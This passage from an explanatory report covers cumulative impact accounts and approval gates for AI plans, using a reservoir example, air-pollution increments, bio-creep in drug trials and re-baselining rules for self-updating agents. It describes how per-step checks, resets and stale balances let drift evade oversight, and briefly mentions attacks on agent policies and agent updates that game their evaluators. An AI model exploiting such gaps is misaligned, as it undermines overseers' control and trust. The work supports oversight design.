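For the test in the last step, let $M$ be the total measured effect of finished plans, $P$ the total predicted effect of plans that the gate has approved but that are still running, $c$ the predicted effect of the new plan, and $C$ the cap. The plan passes if

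$$M + P + c \le C$$

and if $c$ is also within the per-step threshold $\tau$. When a plan finishes, its prediction leaves $P$ and its measured effect enters $M$. If four draws of a predicted 2 units each turn out to take 2.5, the account stands at 10 instead of 8, and the evaluator has learned to add a margin to the next prediction. A plan that installs an automatic pump never quite finishes, so its future draws stay in $P$ until someone switches the pump off.

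The evaluator can calculate $M$ by adding up the effects plan by plan or by comparing the current level with the estimated no-AI level. The two methods agree for the reservoir, because every draw is a loss. Where some effects cancel, the sum can be larger than the overall change, but it can't be smaller if the measure obeys the triangle inequality. It is worth calculating both with such a measure, because if the direct comparison gives the larger number, either some effect is missing from the records or the estimate of the no-AI level is wrong.

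### A cap of 12 units

The table shows what each account at the reservoir would read after the next draw of 2 units, with a cap of 12. When an account blocks a plan, the AI system stays idle for that cycle.

| Cycle | Account measured from the inaction baseline | Account measured from the initial state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, passes | 3, passes |
| 4 | 8, passes | 12, passes |
| 5 | 10, passes | 15, blocks |
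| 6 | 12, passes | 16, blocks |
| 7 | 14, blocks | 17, blocks |

The inaction account blocks the seventh plan, after the AI system has drawn exactly 12 units. The initial-state account blocks the fifth, when the AI system has drawn only 8, because it also counts 4 units of natural loss. In cycle 5, the level falls to 87 even though the AI system does nothing, and the account reads 13. If the AI system had never drawn water, natural loss alone would have breached the cap by cycle 13. From then on, the gate would block every plan except those that hold water back.

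The inaction account is fairer to the AI system but protects the reservoir less. After the sixth plan, the level is 82, and natural loss takes it to the danger level of 70 in cycle 18, twelve cycles earlier than without the AI system. A cap of 12 therefore protects the reservoir only for a task that ends by cycle 17. A longer task needs a smaller cap, or a separate rule that stops all draws when the level nears 70. The separate rule is probably better, since it still works if natural loss is faster than expected.

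### Choosing a scale

The evaluator knows where harm begins, so it can calculate the reservoir's cap by subtraction. With a more abstract measure, such as attainable utility, nobody knows whether a total of 0.3 is a lot.

Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility measures impact in units set by a small reference action. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the penalty the agent calculates for switching it on is one unit. The designers allow the agent $N$ units in total. The formula divides every penalty by $N$ units, and the agent's task is worth at most 1, so an agent whose total would exceed $N$ units always does better by doing nothing.

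The agent recalculates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest nonzero value so far, so the allowance doesn't grow if the reference action becomes more disruptive. If the unit is zero, the penalty is so large that no action is worth taking except doing nothing. Turner suggested starting with a small $N$ and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. He agreed with a critic that this invites greedy people to keep raising $N$, but saw no better way to find a safe level.

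Turner also had to make his penalty take past impact into account. In its first form, it counted only the impact of the plan the agent was considering. An agent that received a small penalty for each press of a button would never plan a long series of presses, but if it was unlucky and got no reward, it would plan a few more, and then a few more after that. Turner's correction subtracts all past penalties from any plan that involves acting. The total resets to zero only at the end of an epoch, which he suggested should last 100 years.

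An approver could use the reference action without the rest of the theory. A limit of "no more than six ordinary draws" is easier to discuss than a number on an unfamiliar scale. But the unit measures the size of a change, not its harm, and a seventh ordinary draw matters much more at 72 units than at 90.

### Gross and net accounts

A *gross* account adds every charge and never subtracts. Turner's penalty works this way, since a sum of absolute values can't fall as terms are added. This is the safe choice, because no later plan can lower the total to allow more damage.

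A running account also discourages repair. Suppose the account stands at 12 and the AI system proposes to pipe 2 units into the reservoir from a nearby river. If the measure counts changes in both directions, the repair would raise the total to 14, so the gate blocks it. If the measure counts only losses, the repair passes but the total stays at 12. Repairs then never lead to another approved draw, so a planning model that learns from approvals has no incentive to propose them.

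A *net* account subtracts the 2 units and leaves room for one more draw. This encourages repair, but it also rewards bad offsetting, such as putting the rescued vase back on the belt. A gain in one place can also hide a loss in another. The river water might have fed a wetland that isn't in the account, or be too dirty to drink. And a net account that returns to 0 doesn't show that people downstream may have gone short of water in the weeks in between.

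American air-pollution regulators have had to decide when a repair counts. When a factory changes its equipment, they add up increases and decreases in emissions across the whole site to find out whether the change is a major one. eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the continuously updated online text of the federal rule, allows credit for a decrease only on conditions that include the following:

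- The decrease has to fall between five years before construction begins and the date of the new increase.
- Regulators must not have relied on it already for a permit that is still in effect.
- It has to be enforceable in practice from the time construction begins.
- It needs to have about the same significance for public health and welfare as the increase.
- The site gets credit only for going below what it actually emitted or was allowed to emit, whichever is lower.

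Most of these conditions carry over to the reservoir. The AI system would get credit only for water of the same quality in the same reservoir, only after the gauge showed it, only once, and never for more than it took. The vase also requires that undoing the purpose of the task never earn credit. With those limits, a net account seems better than a gross one for changes that people can fully reverse. The gross total is right for anything else, such as deleted records without a backup.

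The air rule also applies a per-step test first, so a site's net total matters only if a project causes a significant increase by itself. A series of small projects could therefore avoid the net calculation, unless regulators treated them as a single project. An AI system's account should include every plan, however small, because its purpose is to track how small changes add up.

### One total or a cap for each quantity

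A single total needs only one cap, but someone has to decide how many units of water equal one deleted record. It also lets the AI system use the whole allowance on one category. If water, spending and access rights share a cap of 36 points, a series of plans could use all 36 on water and drain the reservoir below the danger level.

Separate caps of 12 points each would prevent this. They also remove the need to convert between quantities, and a gain in one can't offset a loss in another. The drawbacks are that the list of quantities is longer and still never complete, and that changes in several quantities may do harm together even if each stays just under its cap. An evaluator could use separate caps for the few quantities where the danger is well understood. If a broad measure such as relative reachability ever becomes practical outside grid worlds, the evaluator could add it to look for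 large changes elsewhere.

### Several AI systems at one reservoir

An inaction baseline gives strange results when another AI system would have done the same work. Suppose two systems share the job of supplying water, and each draws the 2 units whenever the other doesn't. If either system had done nothing, the other would have drawn the water, so both systems' accounts read 0 even though the level falls by 3 units per cycle. Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice this problem with impact measures.

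The solution is to keep one account for all the AI systems and compare the level with what it would have been if none of them had acted. After the first cycle, that account correctly shows 2.

Dividing the total harm between the systems is harder. If harm equals the square of the total drawn, and two systems draw 2 units each, the total harm is 16. The system counted first seems to cause 4, and the other 12. Averaging over both orders gives 8 each, which economists call the Shapley value. This is fair in a sense, but it requires a prediction for every possible combination of systems, and almost none of those combinations ever occurred. A cap on the joint total doesn't depend on the division, so an evaluator needs the division only to decide which system should give way when there isn't enough room for both.

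### Two approvals from the same balance

A shared account creates a timing problem. If the account stands at 10 and two systems each propose a draw of 2 units at the same moment, two evaluators may both read 10, calculate 12, and approve, bringing the total to 14.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this *stale authorization*. They consider two rules for an AI agent that transfers money. The first, a per-step threshold, blocks any transfer of more than 10 credits, so the software that enforces it, called a *policy engine*, can apply it using the request alone. The second, a cumulative cap, blocks a transfer if it would take the team's spending over the past 24 hours above a limit. For example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. An ordinary conflict check finds nothing wrong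 because neither transfer touches the other's account, but together they bring spending to 11.

The same thing happens more slowly when a person has to approve a transfer. The reviewer sees a balance of 9 and takes time to decide. Meanwhile, another transfer goes through, and by the time the reviewer approves the first one, the budget no longer has room for it.

Peng and Wu built a system called MasuGate to prevent this. It allows only outcomes that could have resulted from handling the requests one at a time, with each checked against the balance just before it took effect. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A simple check before each transfer let through 79.4 on average over five runs. The policy engine Cedar let through 80.8 when the application supplied the balance along with each request. MasuGate let through exactly 50 every time.

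MasuGate locks only the budget that a transfer affects. A single lock over the whole system would also have worked, but it would have made every transfer wait its turn, even when the transfers affected different budgets. With 16 budgets and 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, MasuGate handled 86.4 transfers per second, compared with 52.7 for the single lock. When the transfers took almost no time, the single lock was slightly faster.

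When a transfer needs human approval, MasuGate can either check the balance again after the reviewer decides or reserve the amount while the reviewer is deciding. Checking again always protects the budget, but in a test where other transfers competed for the same budgets, every waiting approval became useless because a competing transfer had already used the budget. Reservations preserved every approval. They serve the same purpose as $P$ in the test for a new plan, and they work only if the gate reads the balance and makes the reservation in one uninterrupted step.

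The most realistic test had 256 simulated purchases that shared team budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 on average, of which 59.0 were valid. Omnigent, another tool for controlling agents, completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid. The Microsoft toolkit keeps a running account of each agent's daily costs, and no agent exceeded its daily limit in any run. But an account protects only the quantities recorded in it. The violations were in team budgets and stock, which the toolkit checked before each purchase without reserving anything.

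These were scripted tests with no language models, and Peng and Wu deliberately made conflicts common. The results show that stale balances can make a cap fail, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary company. MasuGate's guarantee also holds only if every change goes through MasuGate, so a maintenance script that writes directly to the database would break it.

A limit on the past 24 hours is also only partly cumulative. A team that spends its 10 credits every day stays within the limit but spends 3,650 in a year. This may be what people want for money, because each year has a new budget. But the reservoir doesn't refill, so a daily limit would only determine how fast it declines.

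### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Some policy engines record what an agent has done without adding anything up. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe one from Google. When a user sets a task, a language model reads only the request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a policy that states which sequences of actions the agent may take. If the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender in that list, and only in an amount that appears there. A fixed list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anyone.

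The researchers tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence of actions would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the language model, while lists of permitted tools ruled out between 82.7% and 86.8%. On Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the lists ruled out 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a permitted action, such as what the agent wrote in a file.

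The policies had little effect on how many ordinary tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with a policy completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without one. On Toolathlon, their success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted rate, but the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because the policy took time to write.

Each Sapien policy covers a single task, which is an important limitation for controlling cumulative drift. Within that task, Sapien can collect the results of repeated actions in a list, and its checks are ordinary Python functions, so a policy could probably add up payments and stop at a limit. The next task starts with a new policy and an empty list, so a hundred tasks that each draw 2 units from the reservoir would all comply. Tiffany and colleagues designed the system to stop actions that the user didn't ask for, but drift usually consists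 of requested actions. An evaluator who wanted to use Sapien with a running account would have to keep the account outside the policies and make it available to each one.

### The Clean Air Act

The United States has used a cumulative account for air pollution since the 1970s. The program, called *prevention of significant deterioration*, applies to areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require. Without it, new factories could pollute such an area until its air only just met those standards.

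The reference point is the *baseline concentration*, roughly the level of a pollutant in an area's air when the first large new source applies for a permit. The *increment* is how far the concentration may rise above that baseline. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* (2015) distinguishes the increment from the national standard, which is a ceiling on the concentration itself. The area therefore has two limits, like a reservoir with a cap of 12 units and a rule that stops all draws near 70.

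Each state can run the program under its own rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Ambient Air Increments* sets limits in micrograms per cubic meter. Class I areas, which include large national parks, have the strictest protection.

| Pollutant | Period | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | Annual average | 1 | 4 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 24-hour maximum | 2 | 9 |
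| Particles up to 10 micrometers (PM10) | Annual average | 4 | 17 |
| Particles up to 10 micrometers (PM10) | 24-hour maximum | 8 | 30 |
| Sulfur dioxide | Annual average | 2 | 20 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 24-hour maximum | 5 | 91 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 3-hour maximum | 25 | 512 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Annual average | 2.5 | 25 |

These are separate caps, so a factory can't make up for too much sulfur dioxide by emitting fewer particles. Because the caps cover different periods, a few very bad hours can break a limit even when the annual average is low, although under the U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* an area may exceed each of the shorter limits once a year. Fine particles had no increment of their own until EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010), more than thirty years after Congress passed the 1977 amendments to the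 Act.

The 2010 rule also introduced screening levels for fine particles. According to the text in *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs*, a new source in a Class II area met the requirement automatically if it would by itself raise the annual average by less than 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter. Fourteen factories that each added 0.29 at the same spot would all have passed, but together they would have added 4.06, more than the Illinois limit of 4. The screening levels later came before a federal appeals court, so they may no longer apply in this form. They show how easily a per-step test can get back into a cumulative scheme, because people don't want to do a full calculation for a tiny contribution. A safer shortcut would be to skip the detailed study for small plans but still add their effects to the running account.

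The law professor John-Mark Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, found that the baseline concentration was rarely measured and written down in practice. Regulators generally tracked the increment by listing emissions and using computer models to estimate their effect on the air, without monitoring the air itself. In his view, the agency ran the program in a way that avoided setting baseline values at all and favored industrial growth.

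Congress seems to have wanted actual measurements. The statute calls for a year of continuous air monitoring before a company applies for a permit, unless the state decides that a shorter period is enough. The agency argued in court that monitoring was mostly infeasible and its accuracy questionable. In 1979, a federal appeals court rejected that argument and held that Congress wanted monitoring to "impose a certain discipline on the use of modeling techniques". The agency then required measurements but allowed exemptions, and in 1996 it proposed to let permitting authorities drop the measurements when they saw no need for them. Stensvaag reports that the proposal apparently went no further.

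Companies understandably objected that a year of monitoring is expensive and delays construction, and that a model is often good enough to show that a factory will stay well within the limit. An organization that wants to start using an AI system will feel the same pressure to skip the measurements. Skipping them saves time and money at first but causes problems much later, when the approved changes have nearly reached the limit and people disagree about the starting level.

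### Cumulative effects in environmental review

Another American law, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Regulations issued in 1978 required them to include the cumulative impact, meaning the effect of a proposed action together with other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible for them. The law set no cap on cumulative impact, so an agency could still approve the action once it had considered the total.

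The legal basis for this is now weaker. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulations, withdrew them in 2025. That year, the Supreme Court decided in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing a proposed railway in Utah did not have to study the separate oil drilling and refining projects that the line might encourage. The Act still requires agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of what they propose, but how far they look at accumulated effects now depends more on their own procedures.

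### When the no-AI estimate gets old

An inaction account has the same main weakness as its baseline: the world without the AI system becomes harder to estimate over time. A forecast of the reservoir's natural loss that is accurate over ten cycles may be useless over a thousand.

Forecast errors can distort the measured effect of the AI system after only six cycles. If a drought raises the natural loss from 1 unit per cycle to 1.5, the level after six draws is 79. The original forecast without the AI system was 94, so the direct comparison gives an effect of 15 units, although the AI system drew only 12. In a wet period with a natural loss of 0.5, the level would be 85 and the comparison would give 9, which could allow draws that should have been blocked.

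A meter on the pump reads 12 in both cases. The advantage of adding up effects plan by plan is that each entry needs only a measurement or a short prediction that someone can soon check. Errors still accumulate, but more slowly if they are independent. With a typical error of 0.5 units per plan, the total after 100 plans would be off by about 5 units if the errors were independent, compared with 50 if they all went the same way. However, the sum leaves out any effect that nobody thought to record.

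An evaluator can also update the forecast with what happened. Feeding the real drought into the model lowers the no-AI level from 94 to 91, and the comparison gives 12 again. This works for the weather because the AI system doesn't affect it. Updating the forecast with the village's water use would be a mistake if the village uses more because the AI system has made water cheaper. The extra use would then become part of the baseline, and the account would leave it out.

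A similar reservoir with no AI system would give an independent check, but a good match may be hard to find. Measured values can also replace old assumptions about what each source contributes. In 2001, the EPA issued a memorandum about using data from continuous monitors instead of emissions calculated from permit limits when tracking an increment.

None of this helps much when a company has reorganized itself around an AI system over several years. In that case, it is more honest to stop estimating what would have happened without the AI and instead cap things that people can count directly, such as money spent, records deleted or permissions granted. These totals measure less than an evaluator would like to know, but they don't get harder to check as the cycles add up.

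## Deciding when the reference point may be moved

Counts of deleted records or granted permissions stay easy to check for years, but they start on some date, and someone will eventually want to restart them. *Re-baselining* means replacing the fixed reference point with a later state of the world. Some accounts of cumulative change become useless without it, but it can also remove from an account the changes it was meant to add up.

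### What goes wrong either way

Suppose the town asks the AI system to move 10 units of water from the reservoir into a new storage tank. Everyone is happy with the tank, but the cumulative account now stands at 10 out of a cap of 12, so the gate will allow only one more ordinary draw. A change that people asked for counts toward the cap just as a leak would. Over a long task, requested changes may make up most of the difference between the world and the reference point.

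The starting date is also arbitrary. An organization switches on an AI system when the software is ready, which may be after a wet winter. The initial-state baseline is then an unusually full reservoir, and a return to the ordinary level uses up part of the cap. If the system starts after a drought, the baseline is a low level that nobody wants to preserve.

Restarting the account from time to time seems to solve both problems. Suppose the evaluator resets it every five cycles, takes the current level as the new starting point, and keeps the cap of 12 units on the AI system's own draws:

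| Reset after cycle | Level | Account just before the reset | Total drawn since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 55 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

The AI system uses 10 units in each period, so the gate never blocks anything. The water level reaches 70, where serious harm begins, at the second reset, and by cycle 20 the plans have drawn 40 units. An evaluator who looks only at the account sees the same 10 every time. Waiting longer between resets doesn't help much, because a scheduled reset limits only the rate at which the AI system draws water. With a reset every seven cycles, the gate blocks one plan in seven, and the AI system still draws 12 units per period for as long as there is water.

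The evaluator doesn't need to reset the reference point for the storage tank, and can instead exclude the tank as an intended effect, like the rescued vase. The rule that stops all draws near 70 still applies, even if the tank is popular.

### Drugs tested against the last approved drug

The closest quantitative evidence on moving reference points comes from medical statistics. When a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new treatment with the existing one. In a *non-inferiority trial*, the new treatment passes if it isn't worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. A small loss of benefit may be acceptable if the new treatment is easier to take or has fewer side effects.

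But if each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, the losses in benefit can add up until a useless drug passes. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*. If every drug kept exactly half of its predecessor's benefit, the eleventh would have about 0.1% of the benefit of the first.

To find out when this would happen, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials, running 1,000 series for each combination of settings. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten each compared a new drug with the current standard. The first drug was truly effective, with patients on the placebo suffering the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of treated patients. A new drug passed if the data showed that it kept at least half of the standard's benefit. In most of the simulations, it became the new standard only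 if its estimated benefit was also higher than the standard's. The researchers called a drug ineffective if the ratio of the placebo rate to the drug's rate was 1.10 or less, and harmful if it was below 1.

Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In the worst such setting, the typical new drug was much weaker than the first and each trial stopped after only 100 bad outcomes. Even there, 6.0% of series led to approval of an ineffective drug and 1.0% to approval of a harmful one.

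This is better than the reservoir's record with resets, and the method explains much of the difference. To estimate how a new standard compared with the placebo, Everson-Stewart and Emerson added its measured advantage or disadvantage to the old standard's estimated benefit, and added up the uncertainties as well. The placebo therefore remained the reference point for the whole series, even when the comparison drug changed. The margin also shrank whenever the standard got weaker, because it was always half of the standard's benefit. A similar rule at the reservoir would let the AI system draw at most half of the water still above the danger level in each period. Ignoring natural loss, it could draw 15 units, then 7.5, then 3.75, and the water level would never fall to 70.

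The method did much worse when a drug's benefit changed between trials. The researchers assumed that the drugs worked only in some patients and that the share of such patients fell steadily, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Up to 16.3% of series then led to an ineffective drug and up to 4.9% to a harmful one. Larger trials helped less than before, because a bigger sample doesn't correct an old estimate that no longer applies. When the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about the standard's benefit, these maximums rose to 48% and 36%.

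In one setting with the same falling share of patients, no series led to an ineffective drug when new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the first drug. When new drugs were instead slightly weaker than the *current* standard, 23.3% of series led to an ineffective drug and 12.7% to a harmful one, even though the analysis handled uncertainty correctly. An AI planning model is in the second situation if it starts from the latest approved state and makes things slightly worse each time.

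Errors in the first measurement also affected much later trials. In one setting that the researchers examined closely, 19 of the 1,000 series led to an ineffective drug, typically not until the ninth trial. The first trial in those series had produced a noticeably higher estimate of the original drug's benefit than in the others, which made it easier for every later drug to look acceptable.

### Software updates tested against old versions

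The maker of medical software could change its product every month, whereas drug companies rarely change an approved drug. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares six policies for approving such software updates automatically. It simulates a program that classifies patients as ill or healthy, and scores the program on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if neither score falls by more than 0.05 and at least one improves.

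In the first simulation, the proposed versions gradually got worse. Each was 0.025 worse than the currently approved version on one score and 0.0125 better on the other. Each such update is acceptable on its own, but two consecutive updates that favor opposite scores leave the program 0.0125 worse on both. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the specificity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 runs. Sensitivity was almost the same.

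| Policy | What it compares a proposal with | Proposals get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; it keeps the first version | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing; it approves everything | not reported | 0.712 |
| Baseline | The first version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 0.781 | 0.799 |
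| BABR | Every version approved so far | 0.782 | 0.799 |

The first simulation confirms the worry about resets. Under the Reset policy, the program declined from 0.787 to 0.719 through updates that each looked acceptable, while the Baseline policy stopped the decline almost immediately.

In the second simulation, the fixed reference did worse. The first version was poor, so once the program had improved, nearly any later version could beat it. The Baseline policy ended up with about 43 approved versions, including many that lost earlier gains. A fixed reference point only prevents things from becoming worse than they were at the start, so any improvement since then can be lost. This problem doesn't arise at the reservoir, where the level only falls, but it would in a company whose records had become more accurate since the AI system arrived.

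BAC and BABR avoided both failures. Both policies require a new version to be acceptable compared with every earlier version. A long series of tests will eventually let a bad update through by chance, so the policies also limit the permitted error. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds at or below 0.2. BABR allows more error after the program has clearly improved.

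This caution slows down good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement of 4 percentage points, the average specificity over the run was 0.753 with BAC and 0.770 with Reset. The policies also depended on stable conditions. In another simulation, each proposal was worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them and ended with a specificity of 0.632, while the first version would have scored 0.772. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same.

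These are computer simulations, and the researchers designed the first one to produce bio-creep. It therefore shows that resets can cause a decline, but not how often real manufacturers would propose such updates. Feng and colleagues doubted that any automatic policy could both limit errors indefinitely and approve good changes quickly. They suggested that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

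An approver can easily copy the idea behind BAC when the quantity is a recorded number. Whoever proposes a new reference point for the reservoir can compare it with every earlier one in a minute.

### The American rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets medical device manufacturers agree on changes with it in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan, which should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without applying again each time. The guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

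The law behind these plans also restricts the reference point. Makers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which regulators call the *predicate*. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has allowed only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under one of these plans, to serve as a predicate.

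So a manufacturer may improve its software twenty times under a plan, but the twentieth version doesn't become the standard for the next product just because it is in use. The reference point moves only when the agency reviews a new version. Small changes can still add up over a long series of reviewed devices, each equivalent to the last. But the rule separates permission to make a change from permission to use the changed version as the reference for later changes, and an approval gate for AI plans could do the same.

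### Testing a new reference against the old one

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes two reference points for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. An update has to improve on the current version in at least one main objective. It also has to preserve a list of protected capabilities, compared with a fixed earlier version. A coding agent might therefore have to write better programs than it did last week while staying about as careful with private data as it was at the start.

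The fixed version will eventually go out of date. Replacing it requires a *bridge test*, which compares the proposed new reference with the old one on every protected capability. Let $Q(A)$ be the score of version $A$ on one protected capability. The successive references are $A^{(0)}, A^{(1)}, \dots, A^{(K)}$, and the $k$-th replacement may lower the score by at most $\rho_k$. An ordinary update may score at most $\epsilon$ below the current reference.

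To find the largest possible loss since the start, write the total difference as a chain:

$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) = \big[Q(A) - Q(A^{(K)})\big] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[Q(A^{(k+1)}) - Q(A^{(k)})\big]$$

The first bracket is at least $-\epsilon$ and each of the others is at least $-\rho_k$, so

$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\Big(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\Big)$$

Suppose the first reference scores 0.90 on careful handling of private data, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, and every $\rho_k$ is 0.01. After four replacements, the current version must still score at least $0.90 - 0.02 - 0.04 = 0.84$. This minimum is the same whether the agent adopted ten updates or ten thousand in between. If instead every update automatically became the new reference with a tolerance of 0.02, forty updates could lower the score by 0.80.

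In each bridge test at the reservoir, the evaluator could compare the proposed reference with the level the old one implies and allow a difference of up to 2 units. The reset after cycle 5 would then fail, because the reservoir has 85 units and would have had 95 without the AI system.

The bound grows with every replacement, and Lonkar sets no limit on how many there can be. An organization could limit this growth by fixing a total for all the $\rho_k$ in advance. Once the replacements had used up that total, a new reference would have to be at least as good as the old one. The terms can be added only if every bridge test uses the same measure on the same kind of task. If the agent has moved from writing software to answering customers, a chain of comparisons no longer measures how far it has come from the start.

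Lonkar focuses mostly on making the comparisons reliable. The test data must be new to the agent, and a sample of the evaluator's scores must be checked against a more trustworthy procedure, because an update may only have taught the agent to please the evaluator. All the tests, including bridge tests, share one error budget, so later tests must meet a stricter standard. Under one set of planning assumptions, the first test needs about 85,000 observations per capability and the hundredth needs about 232,000.

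In a simulation of 3,000 series of ten updates each, when the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, a gate without the check accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 series, while a gate with the check accepted none. The gate with the check also rejected some good updates. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of them, depending on how biased the evaluator was. When the sample for the check showed much less bias than the real evaluations had, the gate accepted a harmful update in every series.

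Lonkar acknowledges that nobody has tried the scheme on a real agent. The simulation also tested only the acceptance of updates and never replaced the reference, so only the algebra supports the bridge tests. The algebra is sound, but a team would still have to decide which capabilities to protect, and the agent could get worse without limit at any capability left off the list.

### Restarting when a task is done

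Most organizations would naturally start a new account when a task ends. Vika proposed a version of this for agents that maximize a reward. Her hybrid baseline is an inaction baseline that restarts whenever the agent receives a reward for its task. She explained in a comment that it starts at the rewarded state and tracks what would happen from then on if the agent did nothing.

In the vase example, the baseline restarts when the agent takes the vase off the belt, so the agent has no more reason to put it back than with stepwise inaction. But on the trip to the store, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so it still has a reason to close the door on its way out.

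If the agent leaves the door open anyway, the restart makes the open door part of the new baseline. Vika therefore adds an inaction rollout at each restart, to catch harm that is already on its way. She also assumes that rewards are rare and that the agent gets none for partial progress. If every draw from the reservoir earned a reward, the baseline would restart every cycle and the account would never exceed 2. The agent might also go after small, quick rewards because each one clears its record.

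Her post presents the hybrid as a fallback for when designers can't write a better reward, and she reports no experiments with it. A person who signs off on a finished task can improve on the hybrid by separating what the task was for from what else happened along the way, which a reward doesn't do. The approver can add the intact vase to the new baseline and still count the open door as a change the AI made.

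### When the surroundings have changed

A reference point can stop being relevant even when the AI system hasn't changed. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, discusses this for robots that must be certified before they start work. The certificate describes a range of acceptable behavior, and monitoring measures how far the robot strays from it. That distance can grow because the warehouse has a new layout, even though the robot is as good as ever.

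Eide and Holt argue that the two cases need different responses. If the robot has got worse, its operators should restrict it or take it out of service. If the surroundings have changed beyond the certificate's conditions, the baseline is no longer valid, and the operators need to recertify the robot or revise the conditions under which it may work.

The draft also describes what happens to an account that can never be reset. Suppose a robot's permissions depend on its worst score so far. That score can never rise, and over a long enough period some sensor will produce a false reading, so the robot would gradually lose its permissions even if it never made a mistake. The draft therefore requires confirmation before a single bad reading counts, and it allows recertification to replace the old minimum. The raw logs stay intact, and any confirmed failure that led to the recertification must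 become one of the new tests.

This seems right for a robot in a warehouse that other people rearrange. It is riskier when the AI system's own plans change the surroundings. At cycle 10, the reservoir is missing 30 units, 20 of which the AI system drew. Somebody could truthfully say that this is no longer the reservoir for which the town approved the system and that the baseline of 100 units is out of date. If the town accepts a new baseline on those grounds, it will be using the system's own effects as a reason to stop counting them. Before anyone declares a baseline invalid, they need to work out how much of the change came from the system's plans.

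### Reference points that move unnoticed

Everyone at least knows about a formal reset, but a reference point can also move without anyone deciding to move it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation begins, the stocks are smaller, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Scientists had little use for such stories, so they lost sight of how abundant fish had once been.

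An operator who starts work at the reservoir after cycle 8 finds 76 units in it and may well assume that is the usual level. An AI evaluator that sees only the last few plans is in the same position at every review. The starting values in the cumulative account can prevent this mistake if whoever judges the next plan sees them.

A written record isn't always enough. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Engineers documented this damage, which the design didn't allow for. But each time a shuttle came back safely, they found a reason to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and the next decision started from that judgment. Vaughan called this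 the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, people mostly followed the rules while their idea of what was acceptable slowly widened.

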